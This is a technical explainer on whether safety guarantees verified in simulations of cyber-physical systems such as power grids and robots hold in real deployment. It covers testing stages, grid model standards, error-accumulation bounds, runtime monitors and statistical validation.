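# Do safety results from simulated cyber-physical systems hold in real deployment?

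## What is verified in a simulation and what must carry over

A cyber-physical system, such as a power grid, car, drone or chemical plant, is a physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators. A software mistake can wreck equipment or injure people, so engineers usually test a controller on a simulated version of the process before connecting it to the real one. Much of the evidence for the system's safety therefore comes from the simulator, which never matches the real process exactly. The problem of transfer is whether a safety limit that held in the simulator also holds under real operating conditions.

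A village at the end of a long power line may have solar panels on many of its roofs. Around noon the panels produce more than the houses consume, so the surplus flows back up the line and the voltage in the village rises. Every few seconds, a controller reads the voltage at several points and sends new settings to the inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current. The inverters can cut their output or absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy but raises or lowers the voltage. Control engineers call the physical process the plant, which here consists of the line, the transformer, the panels and the appliances in the houses. The voltage meters are the sensors and the inverters are the actuators. The surroundings, which the controller cannot adjust, are the sunshine, the villagers' habits and the larger grid beyond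 the transformer.

The division between what is verified in a simulation and what must carry over is not entirely clear, because each inverter runs its own control software. A solar, wind or battery installation that connects to the grid through an inverter is called an inverter-based resource. During a disturbance, its software largely determines whether it achieves ride-through, which means staying connected and supporting the grid until voltage and frequency recover.

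### Limits, margins and averages

A safety property is a statement about behaviour that must hold. For the village it might be that the voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit at every moment, where "per unit" means as a fraction of the nominal voltage. The margin at time t is the signed distance to the nearer limit:

m(t) = min(1.05 − v(t), v(t) − 0.95)

The margin of a whole run is the smallest value that m(t) takes. A day on which the voltage stays between 0.97 and 1.04 has a margin of 0.01. A day with a single second at 1.06 has a margin of −0.01, which is a violation even if the voltage stays within limits for the rest of the day. *Graph-Based Convexification of Nested Signal Temporal Logic Constraints for Trajectory Optimization* (2023) also uses the minimum over the interval for "always" in signal temporal logic, a formal language for timed statements about signals. *Model-based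 Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes the margin as roughly how far a signal can shift before whether it meets the requirement changes.

If the simulated voltage peaks at 1.04 and the real voltage never differs from the simulated one by more than 0.005, the real peak is at most 1.045 and the property holds. If the two can differ by 0.015, the real voltage may reach 1.055 and violate the property. In general, the real margin is at least the simulated margin minus the largest difference over the run. That difference is hard to bound because errors can accumulate. The simulation gap is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real system does from the same state and input. Even if this gap is tiny at each step, the simulated and real voltages can drift further apart, since every step starts from a state that earlier errors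 have already changed.

Many newer controllers, trained by reinforcement learning, satisfy a weaker kind of requirement. In reinforcement learning, software improves a control rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximize a numerical reward. To make the result safe, designers add a cost for bad behaviour. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one of the most popular versions, in which each step of a run has a cost between 0 and 1 and later costs are discounted. The expected total, taken over starting states and chance events, must stay below a threshold.

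Suppose a controller passes if the voltage is outside its limits for no more than 15 minutes a day on average, with no discounting. A controller that has no violations on 99 days and leaves the village at 1.10 per unit for all 1,440 minutes of the hundredth averages 14.4 minutes a day, and passes. Discounting can hide more by giving later violations less weight. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a violation 500 steps into a run counts for less than a hundredth of the same violation at the start. According to *Safe Score Matching* (2026), most methods that learn safe behaviour online solve this averaged problem, and even its best solution can break the limit on individual runs. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter alternative, the instantaneous constraint, which must hold at each time step. An average is a sensible target where harm accumulates, as with the slow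 ageing of a transformer, but not where a voltage trips a protective switch the first time it crosses a threshold.

### What "verified" can mean

Papers use "verified" for both proofs and tests, which establish different things. A proof covers every run that the model allows, including runs nobody thought of simulating, but it covers only the model. If the proof assumes that an inverter responds within 100 milliseconds and the real one takes 300, the theorem is still true of the model but doesn't apply to the real system. Tests cover only the runs that somebody chose, so ten thousand simulated days without a violation don't show what would happen on a day unlike any of them.

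Training a controller under a constraint establishes less than a test or a proof does. The learning algorithm pushed an average cost towards its threshold in the situations that arose during training. Until someone tests the finished controller or proves something about it, the constraint only describes what the designers aimed for. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, can draw on training, tests and proofs, but they support different claims.

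### From the desktop to the field

Developers seldom go straight from a desktop simulation to a live grid. Brandl, Kotsampopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced Testing Chain Supporting the Validation of Smart Grid Systems and Technologies*, set out a chain of stages for controllers of microgrids, small grids that can run cut off from the main network. Later stages put real hardware in the place of simulated parts. With the digital twin added, the order is roughly this:

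| Environment | Real | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline simulation | The control algorithm | Plant, sensors, actuators, communication, timing |
| Co-simulation | The control algorithm, sometimes the communication protocol | Plant and devices, and the inputs between exchanges |
| Digital twin | A stream of data from one particular system | How that system behaves beyond the data |
| Controller hardware-in-the-loop | The controller's own hardware, ports and timing | The plant, including ideal power equipment |
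| Power hardware-in-the-loop | A power device such as an inverter, with real current flowing | The rest of the grid, and a faithful connection to it |
| Limited field trial | The whole system at the trial site | That later conditions resemble those of the trial |

In an offline simulation, the algorithm and the grid model typically run in one program, and the signals between them arrive perfectly. Co-simulation separates them into several simulators, each with its own solver. *Co-simulation of Continuous Systems* (Gomes, Thule and colleagues, 2018) describes how a coordinating program, the orchestrator, advances each simulator by a set interval, collects the outputs and passes them on as inputs. The simulators receive no new inputs during the interval, so each extrapolates its inputs from past values. For a model ẋ = F(x, u(t)), with state x and input u, the solver therefore works on ẋ =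 F(x, ũ(t)), where ũ is the extrapolated input. If the village's grid model and its controller exchange values once a second, the grid model simulates a full second using an old inverter setting.

A digital twin fits awkwardly into the sequence because it usually requires the physical system to exist already. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines it as a virtual representation that is continually updated with data from its physical counterpart, can make predictions, and informs decisions. Unlike in an ordinary simulation, information flows both ways between the model and the physical system. Updating a twin of a village feeder fits the model to that feeder rather than to feeders in general, but gives no direct evidence about states the feeder has never entered.

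Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing connects real equipment to a simulator that runs in real time. In controller HIL, the equipment and simulator exchange only signals, within about ten volts either way according to *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2017). This exposes noise, delays and slow processors that a desktop simulation misses, but the results still depend on the simulated side. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Co-Simulation Based Validation of Power System Control Applications*, Otte, Leimgruber and colleagues (2018) connected a real converter's controller board to an emulated converter and a simulated distribution grid, then ran one day in steady state at one-minute steps. This fairly tests whether the parts work together on slow voltage control, but it could not show a fault that lasts a tenth of a second.

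Power HIL adds an amplifier that turns the simulator's numbers into real voltages and currents. Brandl and colleagues describe a microgrid controller that was meant to keep a diesel generator above 30% of its nominal power on sunny days by switching on banks of electrical load. In the early stages of testing, the simulated load banks followed commands ideally. The physical load banks used in the last stage offered only certain steps of power and responded late, so the controller had to work within limits that the earlier tests had not included.

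However, De Carne, Lauss and colleagues point out in *Power Hardware-In-the-Loop for Electrical Systems* that the amplifier, signal converters and filters do not exist in the real grid and can produce artefacts of their own. The loop can also become unstable and damage the laboratory, and Brandl and colleagues note that the measures that keep it stable may make the results less accurate. A sound controller can therefore fail the test, or a bad one can pass because the filters have damped its oscillations. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Simulation-Based Testing of Electric Power Apparatus* (2025) includes methods for assessing the stability and accuracy of such test benches.

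A field trial needs no simulator, but the experimenter loses control over conditions. A summer trial of the village controller, for example, may include no serious fault. De Carne and colleagues list other drawbacks of field trials, including high cost, little room to vary the set-up, and liability for disturbances that a prototype might cause.

A later stage is therefore not better evidence for every property. Fidelity, the closeness of a simulation to the real system, is meaningful only in the respects that matter for a stated use. In *Security-Enhancing Digital Twins*, Eckhart, Ekelhart and colleagues (2023) note that the field has no widely agreed definition of fidelity and split it into measurable parts, including completeness (how much of the system the model includes), abstraction (how much detail it leaves out) and accuracy (how close its outputs are to observed ones). A model can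 predict noon voltages very accurately while leaving out the protective switch. Eckhart and colleagues also warn that agreement with observed values shows how well a model reproduces those data points, but gives only an indication of whether it reproduces the behaviour behind them.

### Where the gap comes from

Wrong parameters are the most common source of model error. A model can have the right equations but use wrong values, such as a delay or voltage threshold copied from a default file. Quint, Bauer and colleagues report in *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability* that by September 2019, California's grid operator had found 6 of the 109 plant models in the first phase of its review acceptable.

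Tuning parameters cannot fix a model that lacks the relevant physics. Grid planners mostly use positive-sequence models, which treat the grid's three phases as one balanced phase and follow averaged values. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models compute the waveform in each phase and can represent an inverter's fast control loops. Quint and colleagues show a simulated fault near a direct-current converter station for which the positive-sequence model predicted a stable response and the EMT model an unstable one. They also show a case where the predictions were reversed, so the positive-sequence model cannot be relied on to err on the side of caution.

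Problems with timing and interfaces include delays, lost messages, extrapolated inputs in co-simulation and numerical error. In a worked example from Gomes and colleagues, a car under cruise control accelerates from rest towards 40 metres per second. With a step of 0.2 seconds, two standard solution methods give speeds of about 5.1 and 4.5 metres per second after one step, while the exact solution is about 4.8. Smaller steps reduce this error but require more computing time.

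Even when a model is accurate within the range where it was tested, the real system may operate outside that range. Engineers commonly check a model of a solar installation by changing the installation's voltage setting slightly and recording the response. A short circuit on a transmission line pushes the installation's inverters into control modes that this test does not reach.

A simulation study can be correct when it is approved but no longer match the equipment two years later, because the equipment changes. Quint and colleagues describe how this happens at a solar installation. The developer, often through a consultant, builds a model to get permission to connect to the grid. Engineers then retune the controls during commissioning, and operators may change them again in later years. The owner often has only the model from the original application.

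### Model verification and model validation

US grid rules now distinguish between verifying a model and validating it. Model verification means confirming, from the documentation of an installation's design and settings, that the model's structure and parameter values represent the equipment. Model validation means "comparing simulation results with measurements" to see how closely the model's behaviour matches. In *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), the federal energy regulator, FERC, accepted these definitions from NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards. The accompanying standard took effect in April 2026, and most of its duties are binding from April 2029, according to Perez's *MOD-026-2 Updates* (2026).

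Computational scientists use the word "verification" differently. Under the definition the National Academies adopt, it means checking whether the computer code solves the model's equations correctly. A grid model could pass that check even if every setting were wrong.

A model can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the owner of a solar installation checks the model against the inverter manual and the settings file, and everything agrees. Then a tree falls across one phase of a nearby line. The installation's output drops to zero for a second, but the model, given the same fault, shows it riding through. The model is a positive-sequence simulation, a type that NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025) describes as generally unsuited to unbalanced faults like this one. Settings files can also be out of date, in which case the model matches the file but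 not the installed equipment. A model can also pass validation and fail verification if two wrong parameters cancel each other in one recorded event, so that the model matches the measurement but not the documents.

Validation is weak for the severe disturbances that matter most for safety. An inverter-based resource's response to a large fault depends on programmable functions, and NERC holds that nobody can confidently extrapolate it from small staged tests. Staging a large fault on a live grid is not feasible, and a natural one may never occur. The standard therefore allows indirect validation in three steps. First, the manufacturer tests a single inverter, for instance in the factory or on a hardware-in-the-loop bench, and checks an electromagnetic transient (EMT) model against the results. Engineers then build an EMT model of the whole installation from these models and check it against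 a staged test or a recorded disturbance. Finally, the planners' simpler model has to agree with the installation's EMT model under simulated faults. For a severe fault, engineers may therefore be able to check the planners' model only against another model, which is itself one or two steps removed from physical measurements.

Under the standard, protection functions, which disconnect equipment when voltage or frequency leaves a set range, need only model verification. The owner must show that the protection settings in the model match the documents, but not that the simulated installation disconnects when the real one does. Checks must be repeated at least every ten years. After a change that alters an installation's dynamic behaviour, the owner has 180 days, or longer by agreement, to supply a new model, and planners may be using an outdated one in the meantime.

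## Theorems on when a guarantee about a model holds for the real system

Control theorists have worked out how far a simulation can drift from the real system when it makes small errors at each step. Under their theorems, a safety property that holds for the model also holds for the real system if the model's error stays below a certain amount. Showing that the error is that small requires measurements of the physical system.

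### How errors accumulate

Suppose the village's voltage controller runs both in a simulator and on the real line, starting from the same voltage, and assume that voltage is the whole state of the system. In one step, the controlled model takes a voltage x to f(x), and the controlled line takes it to F(x). Let g be the largest one-step simulation gap, so |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ g. Let a be the factor by which the controlled model shrinks differences, so two runs of the model that are d apart are at most a·d apart one step later.

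After k steps, the real voltage is xₖ, the simulated voltage is x̂ₖ, and the distance between them is eₖ. To bound the next distance, compare both voltages with f(xₖ), the value the model would predict from the real voltage:

eₖ₊₁ ≤ |F(xₖ) − f(xₖ)| + |f(xₖ) − f(x̂ₖ)| ≤ g + a·eₖ

Each step multiplies the old deviation by a and adds at most g. The deviation is therefore at most g after one step, g + ag after two, and after k steps

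eₖ ≤ g(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹) = g(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a)

If a is below 1, this sum never exceeds g/(1 − a), however long the run lasts. So if the simulation keeps a safety margin of at least g/(1 − a), the real line also stays safe.

With a = 0.9 and g = 0.002 per unit, the deviation can reach 0.02, ten times the one-step gap. If the simulated voltage peaks at 1.04, the real voltage could reach 1.06, so the simulation does not show that the real voltage stays within a limit of 1.05. It may well do so, since errors often partly cancel, but the theorem does not guarantee this. If the simulated peak is 1.03, the real voltage can reach at most 1.05, so the limit is guaranteed to hold.

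Control theorists call a system contracting if a < 1. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) covers the general case by comparing two runs of the same system, one with a bounded disturbance at each step and one without. Here the disturbance is the simulation gap. In continuous time, according to *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024), the eventual distance between two runs is at most ℓ/c times the largest difference between their inputs, where ℓ is how strongly the input affects the system and c is the rate at which differences between the runs shrink.

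If a is above 1, the model magnifies differences and the bound grows with the length of the run. With a = 1.02 and the same g, the bound reaches about 0.17 per unit after 50 steps, which is useless when the limit is only 0.05 above nominal. To guarantee a deviation within 0.01 for those 50 steps, the model would have to be about 17 times more accurate.

The bound becomes too large to be practical well before a reaches 1. At a = 0.99 it levels off at 0.2, ten times its value at a = 0.9. In weakly damped systems, where oscillations take a long time to die out, a is close to 1. For such a system, a controller with stronger damping can shrink the bound as much as a simulator that is ten times more accurate. An oscillation involves at least two state variables, so engineers also need a suitably weighted measure of distance. Otherwise the deviation can appear to grow briefly while the oscillation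 is dying out.

Systems that contract on their own can stop contracting when they are connected. Suppose two neighbouring villages each have a = 0.9 on their own, but at every step a deviation in one village adds 12% of its size to the deviation in the other. If both deviate equally, each deviation can grow by a factor of 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. As a general condition for networks, *Perspectives on Contractivity* requires a matrix of the individual factors and the coupling strengths to be Schur stable, which means that its powers shrink to zero. A result for one feeder must therefore be recalculated when the neighbours install the same controller.

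Engineers can establish a by analysing the model, because the derivation uses a only to compare two runs of the model. They have to establish g by measuring the real line. The measurements only need to cover voltages within g/(1 − a) of the simulated run, because the real voltage cannot leave that band as long as the gap stays below g. Within the band, the gap has to stay below g under all the conditions in which the controller will operate.

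Tests that use small disturbances can make g look smaller than it is. Suppose that at each step the model multiplies any departure from nominal voltage by 0.9, while the real line multiplies it by 1.02. After one step, the model and the real line differ by 0.12 times the initial departure. A test that moves the voltage by 0.01 finds a gap of 0.0012 and appears to confirm that g is below 0.002, although the real system is unstable. A departure of 0.05 produces a gap of 0.006, which exceeds 0.002.

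Sensors, actuators and the controller's timing also contribute to the gap. *Realizable Set Invariance Conditions for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) formally distinguishes a system from a model of it, then adds uncertain sensing and actuation and the effects of a digital controller that acts only at intervals. In the village, for example, the voltage could cross the limit between two readings even if the bound holds at every reading.

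### Simulation-gap functions

A single bound g has to cover the worst state, so it overstates the error everywhere else. A simulation-gap function γ(x, u) bounds the error separately for each state x and input u. A designer can then treat the real system as the model plus a disturbance no larger than γ(x, u), and use established methods to design a controller that tolerates that disturbance.

In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) estimated such functions between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. They chose sample states so that every possible state lay within a distance ε of a sample, then ran the model and the simulator for one step from each sample under every allowed input. They used optimisation to fit a function that was at least as large as every observed difference and whose maximum was as low as possible. To cover the states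 between samples, they added Lε, where L limits how quickly the gap and the fitted function can change between states.

For a pendulum, reducing ε from 0.0110 to 0.0022 lowered the largest value of the bound on angular velocity from 0.2028 to 0.0555. Sampling five times as densely along each of two dimensions takes about 25 times as many samples. The same refinement would take more than 15,000 times as many samples with six state variables, and a distribution grid can have far more than six.

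A controller designed for the simple model alone let the pendulum leave its permitted range in the detailed simulator. A controller designed with the gap function kept it within the range, but from a smaller set of starting states. Sangeerth and colleagues describe the guarantee as 100% correct, but they estimate L from a finite number of samples. If the gap changes abruptly between samples, the estimate may be too low. A protective switch that disconnects an inverter at a threshold makes the gap jump, so no finite L exists there.

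*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network as the gap function, with a formal guarantee that extends to states outside the training data. The data again came from high-fidelity simulators.

The 2024 method also assumes that the simulator gives the same result every time. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (March 2026), Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap tested a controller designed with this method for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point in a simulator with random variation, and the robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs.

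The new method repeats each one-step simulation 1,000 times and compares the average result with the simple model's prediction. It then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average falls far from the true mean, to add an allowance for error in that average. A controller designed with the new gap function had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, and the stated guarantee was 95.95%.

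The theorem is weaker than this result might suggest. It bounds

|E[f̂(x, u, w)] − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

where f is the simple model, f̂ is the simulator, w is the simulator's random noise and E is the average over that noise. The guarantee therefore concerns the expected trajectory. A robot that clears an obstacle by ten centimetres on average can still hit it on some runs, so the absence of collisions is a test result and does not follow from the theorem. There is also reason to doubt the 95.95%. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and input at a time, then treats the resulting probability as if it covered all the sampled pairs together. A joint guarantee would need a correction for the number of pairs.

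The theorem applies to a physical robot only if the simulator is close to reality. Sangeerth and colleagues state this assumption and leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work. That gap adds to the one they estimate between the simple model and the simulator. If the simple model is within 0.002 per unit of the simulator at each step, and the simulator is within 0.003 per unit of the real line, then g is 0.005. With a = 0.9, the real voltage can drift by up to 0.05 per unit from the model's prediction.

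Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap between a simple motion model and physical robots in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. At the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech, they sent wheeled robots to random positions, gave them random commands and compared each robot's state one step later with the model's prediction. The largest of 600 differences was 0.198, in a measure that combines metres and radians. That is about twice the largest change the model allows in one step, so a worst-case bound such as g/(1 − a) would leave little usable room in the 3.2 by 2 metre arena.

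Akella and colleagues added random errors of up to this size to simulated runs, rather than assuming the worst case, and selected controllers that nearly always stayed safe. The controllers then succeeded in all 40 runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on a four-legged robot. The method assumes that real errors behave like the random ones and that later conditions resemble those during the measurements. A worn wheel would violate the first assumption because it pulls the same way at every step, so its errors don't cancel as random ones tend to.

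### Traces that differ in timing

Comparing two runs moment by moment can exaggerate small differences in timing. If the voltage recovers from a deep dip after 1.00 seconds in the simulator and 1.05 seconds on the real line, the traces differ by almost the full depth of the dip for 0.05 seconds, even though a delay that short is minor for many purposes.

The Skorokhod metric allows for such delays by stretching and compressing the timeline of one trace to match the other. A retiming r assigns to each time t in one trace a time r(t) in the other, without breaking the timeline or changing the order of events. The distance between traces x and y is the smallest value, over all retimings, of

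max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest |x(r(t)) − y(t)| )

The first term is the timing error, and the second is the error in value after retiming. Engineers scale time and value beforehand so that one unit of error is equally undesirable in both.

In *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015) proved that if two traces are less than δ apart and one satisfies a formula in a timed temporal logic, the other satisfies a relaxed version of it. Limits on values loosen by an amount that depends on δ, and limits on the time between two events loosen by 2δ, because the earlier event may come δ sooner and the later one δ later.

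Suppose one unit of distance stands for 0.1 seconds or 0.01 per unit of voltage, and the simulated and real traces are less than half a unit apart. They then differ by less than 0.05 seconds in timing and 0.005 per unit in voltage. If the simulated voltage always returns above 0.9 within one second of falling below 0.5, the theorem guarantees that the real voltage always returns above 0.895 within 1.1 seconds of falling below 0.495. To guarantee the original requirement on the real line, the simulated voltage must meet a stricter one, returning above 0.905 within 0.9 seconds whenever it falls below 0.505.

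Deshmukh and colleagues also built a tool that searches for the inputs on which two models differ most. For an aircraft pitch controller, they compared the continuous design with a digital version, counting a difference of 0.5 seconds or 0.08 radians as one unit of distance. The largest distance they found was 0.012 when the digital controller sampled every 0.01 seconds, but 1.51 when it sampled every 0.5 seconds. In another test, two models of an engine's speed control differed only in the controller's numerical integration method. After 296 simulations, the tool found an input that put them 1.04 units apart, just over the permitted distance of 1.

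A search of this kind gives only a lower bound on the largest distance, because the tool may have missed a worse input, but the theorem needs an upper bound. Engineers can check the safety property directly on runs they have already recorded on the real system, so the theorem is useful mainly for runs they haven't recorded. For those runs, they have to assume that the distance stays below δ. Physical tests over the range of expected inputs, such as comparisons of simulated and real drives on test tracks, can support that assumption but cannot prove it.

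Randomness makes the comparison harder, because a real grid does not respond the same way each time the same line fails. According to *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), earlier results on transferring temporal-logic properties from one system to another were for deterministic systems, and researchers have studied random systems less. The paper also describes a looser kind of conformance, under which two systems can conform for a given requirement even though their trajectories are completely different. This may be enough for that requirement, but it is no reason to trust the simulator on another.

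### From a simple model to the full dynamics

Designers often prove safety for a model much simpler than their simulator, because the full equations are too complicated to analyse. They commonly use a control barrier function, b(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must limit how fast b falls, with a stricter limit as b approaches zero. For the village's upper voltage limit, b could be the remaining headroom, 1.05 − v. If the voltage may use up at most half the headroom per second, it can rise by up to 0.01 per second at a voltage of 1.03, but only by 0.001 per second at 1.048.

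Bousias and Pappas (2026), in *Towards X-embodiment safety*, proposed a way to carry a barrier function from a simple model to a more complex one. A simulation function V measures how far apart the two models' states are, and must shrink over time when a suitable rule links their inputs. Each state x₂ of the complex model has a closest counterpart Π(x₂) in the simple one. The new barrier function is

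b₂(x₂) = b₁(Π(x₂)) − φ(V(Π(x₂), x₂))

where b₁ is the original barrier and φ is a margin that grows with the mismatch. The safe region therefore contracts wherever the simple model represents the complex one poorly. The theorem also sets a minimum rate at which φ must grow, to make up for the remaining difference between the two sets of equations.

The test used a simulated four-rotor drone flying among spherical obstacles. The simple model was a point that can accelerate in any direction, and the complex one included the drone's rotation and thrust. The drone's planned path ran into obstacles, but a safety filter based on the transferred barrier made small corrections near them, and the drone avoided them all.

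This experiment does not show how well the margin φ compensates for a poor model. Each quadrotor state is matched to a point with the same position and velocity, so V and φ are both zero there. The extra clearance around the obstacles came from enlarging their radii in advance. The proof also has a gap, because it uses the inequality for every input, while a barrier function by definition guarantees only that some input keeps the simple model safe. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so designers would still need to show that it can always brake or turn in time.

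Even with the proof repaired, the complex model is still a set of equations. Only flight data can show that the actual drone, with worn motors and in gusts of wind, stays within the mismatch the margin allows. Similarly, engineers who transferred a margin from a positive-sequence grid model to an electromagnetic transient model would still need to compare the second model with the installed inverters.

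### Checking the assumptions during operation

Engineers can check a proof's assumptions while the system is running, rather than relying entirely on earlier tests. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that turns a safety proof into an executable program with such checks. It uses ModelPlex to derive the checks, called runtime monitors, from the proof, so passing them implies that the proof still applies.

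The main example is a robot driving down a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. The robot's top speed is V, and its controller acts at least once every ε seconds. The robot can travel at most εV between actions, so the controller may let it keep driving only if d ≥ εV, and otherwise must stop it. With a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and an ε of 220 milliseconds, the threshold εV is 5.5 centimetres.

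A controller monitor, which is a small verified program, checks every command before the motors receive it. If a command breaks the rule, the monitor substitutes a stop command, which the proof has already shown to be safe. Designers can therefore use a complicated or learned controller without verifying it. A plant monitor checks whether the physical world has behaved as the model assumed. If the robot has driven at speed v for t seconds since the last decision, the monitor requires t ≤ ε and a remaining distance of at least v(ε − t). This condition can fail if an obstacle moves towards the robot or the wheels turn faster than commanded.

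Bohrer and colleagues tested a real robot with a deliberately faulty controller that sped up near an obstacle. The monitor caught the fault, and the robot engaged its fallback about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle and stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. If the plant monitor's check fails, stopping is no longer guaranteed to be safe, because the proof relied on the physical assumptions that have just failed. The program then raises an alarm and hands over to a best-effort fallback.

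The guarantee also depends on the sensors. The implementation treats their readings as exact, but the robot's laser sensor could be off by up to three centimetres and detected about 94% of obstacles. The monitor uses the same readings as the controller, so it cannot react to an obstacle the sensor misses. Engineers therefore have to check the sensors' accuracy with physical tests in the lighting, temperatures and other conditions of actual use.

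A monitor for the village could compare each measured voltage with the model's one-step prediction and raise an alarm when the gap exceeds 0.002 per unit. Suppose the simulated peak is 1.02, the deviation has already reached its earlier maximum of 0.02, and the gap rises to 0.005 at every step. With a = 0.9, the deviation can grow to 0.023 after one step and about 0.028 after three, so the real voltage stays below the 1.05 limit. After four steps, the deviation can exceed 0.03 and the voltage can cross the limit, so the alarm is useful only if the fallback takes effect within three steps. If the simulated peak were 1.03, the earlier deviation of 0.02 would already use up the whole margin, and the first step with the larger gap could cause a violation.

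The fallback needs its own safety argument, based on weaker assumptions than the ones that just failed. A slow robot can stop, but a grid has no equally simple safe state. At noon on a sunny day, the village's inverters could switch to a fixed, reduced output that needs neither the model nor the communication link. But during a fault on the transmission line, cutting output or disconnecting could make the disturbance worse, because the grid relies on inverters to ride through it. If thousands of installations used the same model and fallback, one unusual fault could trigger all their monitors at once, and the grid would lose their output when it needed support.

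## How much real-world data a statistical guarantee needs

The deterministic bounds require a limit on the simulation gap under every operating condition, and no finite set of measurements can fully establish that limit. Engineers can instead aim for a weaker guarantee that, with a given confidence, the real system violates its safety property at no more than a given rate. Real trials can support this guarantee without any model, but many trials are needed.

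### Trials without a failure

Suppose the village controller runs for n days without a voltage violation, and every day has the same chance p of a violation, whatever happened on other days. The chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which for small p is

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 days without a violation, or more than eight years in one village. A single violation raises the requirement to about 4,700 days. A rate of one in a thousand still allows an average of one violation a day across a thousand villages.

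A hundred villages could collect 3,000 village-days in a month. However, O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability, and neighbouring villages share weather and transmission lines. If the hundred villages always passed or failed together, the month would supply only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 10% instead of 0.1%.

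A software update can change p, so the clean days before it count only if engineers have a separate argument that the update cannot affect the voltage. Conditions can also change p, so a trial that ran from March to June gives no bound for a heat wave, or for the following year, when twice as many roofs have panels.

### Testing a new controller on the old one's records

A company that updates its controller every few months will never collect 3,000 clean days for any version. It would also have to run each version on the real grid to find out whether that version was safe. Off-policy tests avoid both problems by estimating how a new controller would perform from records of the one already in use. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a control rule.)

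Suppose that at 1.04 per unit the current controller cuts the inverters' output with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2. Waiting leads to 10 minutes of violation on average, and cutting leads to none. A new controller would wait with probability 0.3. Engineers multiply each recorded outcome by an importance weight, which is the new controller's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the current controller's. The weight is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for waiting and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for cutting. The weighted average is 0.2 × 1.5 × 10 = 3 minutes, which equals the average violation the new controller would cause.

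Reweighting past records to evaluate a new controller only works if the current controller sometimes does what the new one would do. A conventional inverter controller always responds to the same reading in the same way, so its records contain no other responses to reweight. Engineers would first have to add some randomness to a live controller.

Over a whole run, the weights of successive actions multiply. Ten decisions to wait give a weight of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess presented in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), therefore caps the product. For each recorded run it computes

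X = Σ γᵗ · min(Wₜ, W_max) · cₜ

where cₜ is the cost at step t, γ is the discount factor, Wₜ is the product of the weights up to that step and W_max is the cap, about 2.7 in the experiments. Some reinforcement-learning methods cap each step's weight at 1 instead. That would defeat the purpose here, because the estimate could then never show, on average, that a candidate costs more than the current controller.

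Dejavu next needs an upper confidence bound on the average of X. An ordinary 95% bound is valid for one look at a data set whose size was fixed in advance. Engineers who recalculate it every week and stop at the first good result have a much higher than 5% chance of passing an unsafe controller. Dejavu uses a betting confidence sequence, which allows for repeated looks. Scale X to a value Y between 0 and 1, and pick a possible average m. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before each run that Y will come in below m:

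Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ · (1 + λₙ(m − Yₙ))

Here Kₙ is the gambler's money after n runs and λₙ is the stake. If the true average is m or higher, the bets are at best fair, and the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, engineers can reject m with 95% confidence once the money reaches 20. The upper bound is the largest m they have not rejected. Because the limit on this probability covers all sample sizes at once, they can check after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

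The zero-failure rule is the special case in which the gambler bets the largest allowed stake, 1/(1 − m). The money after n clean runs is then 1/(1 − m)ⁿ, which for m = 0.001 reaches 20 after about 3,000 runs, but a single failure would leave the gambler with nothing. Dejavu caps the stake at half that maximum and would need about 6,000 clean runs.

The decision rule is to deploy the candidate if

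U + r ≤ ℓ

where U is the upper bound in the original units, ℓ is the cost limit and r is the largest cost that could arise after the recording ends. Otherwise Dejavu collects more records from the current controller, up to a maximum, and then refuses the candidate.

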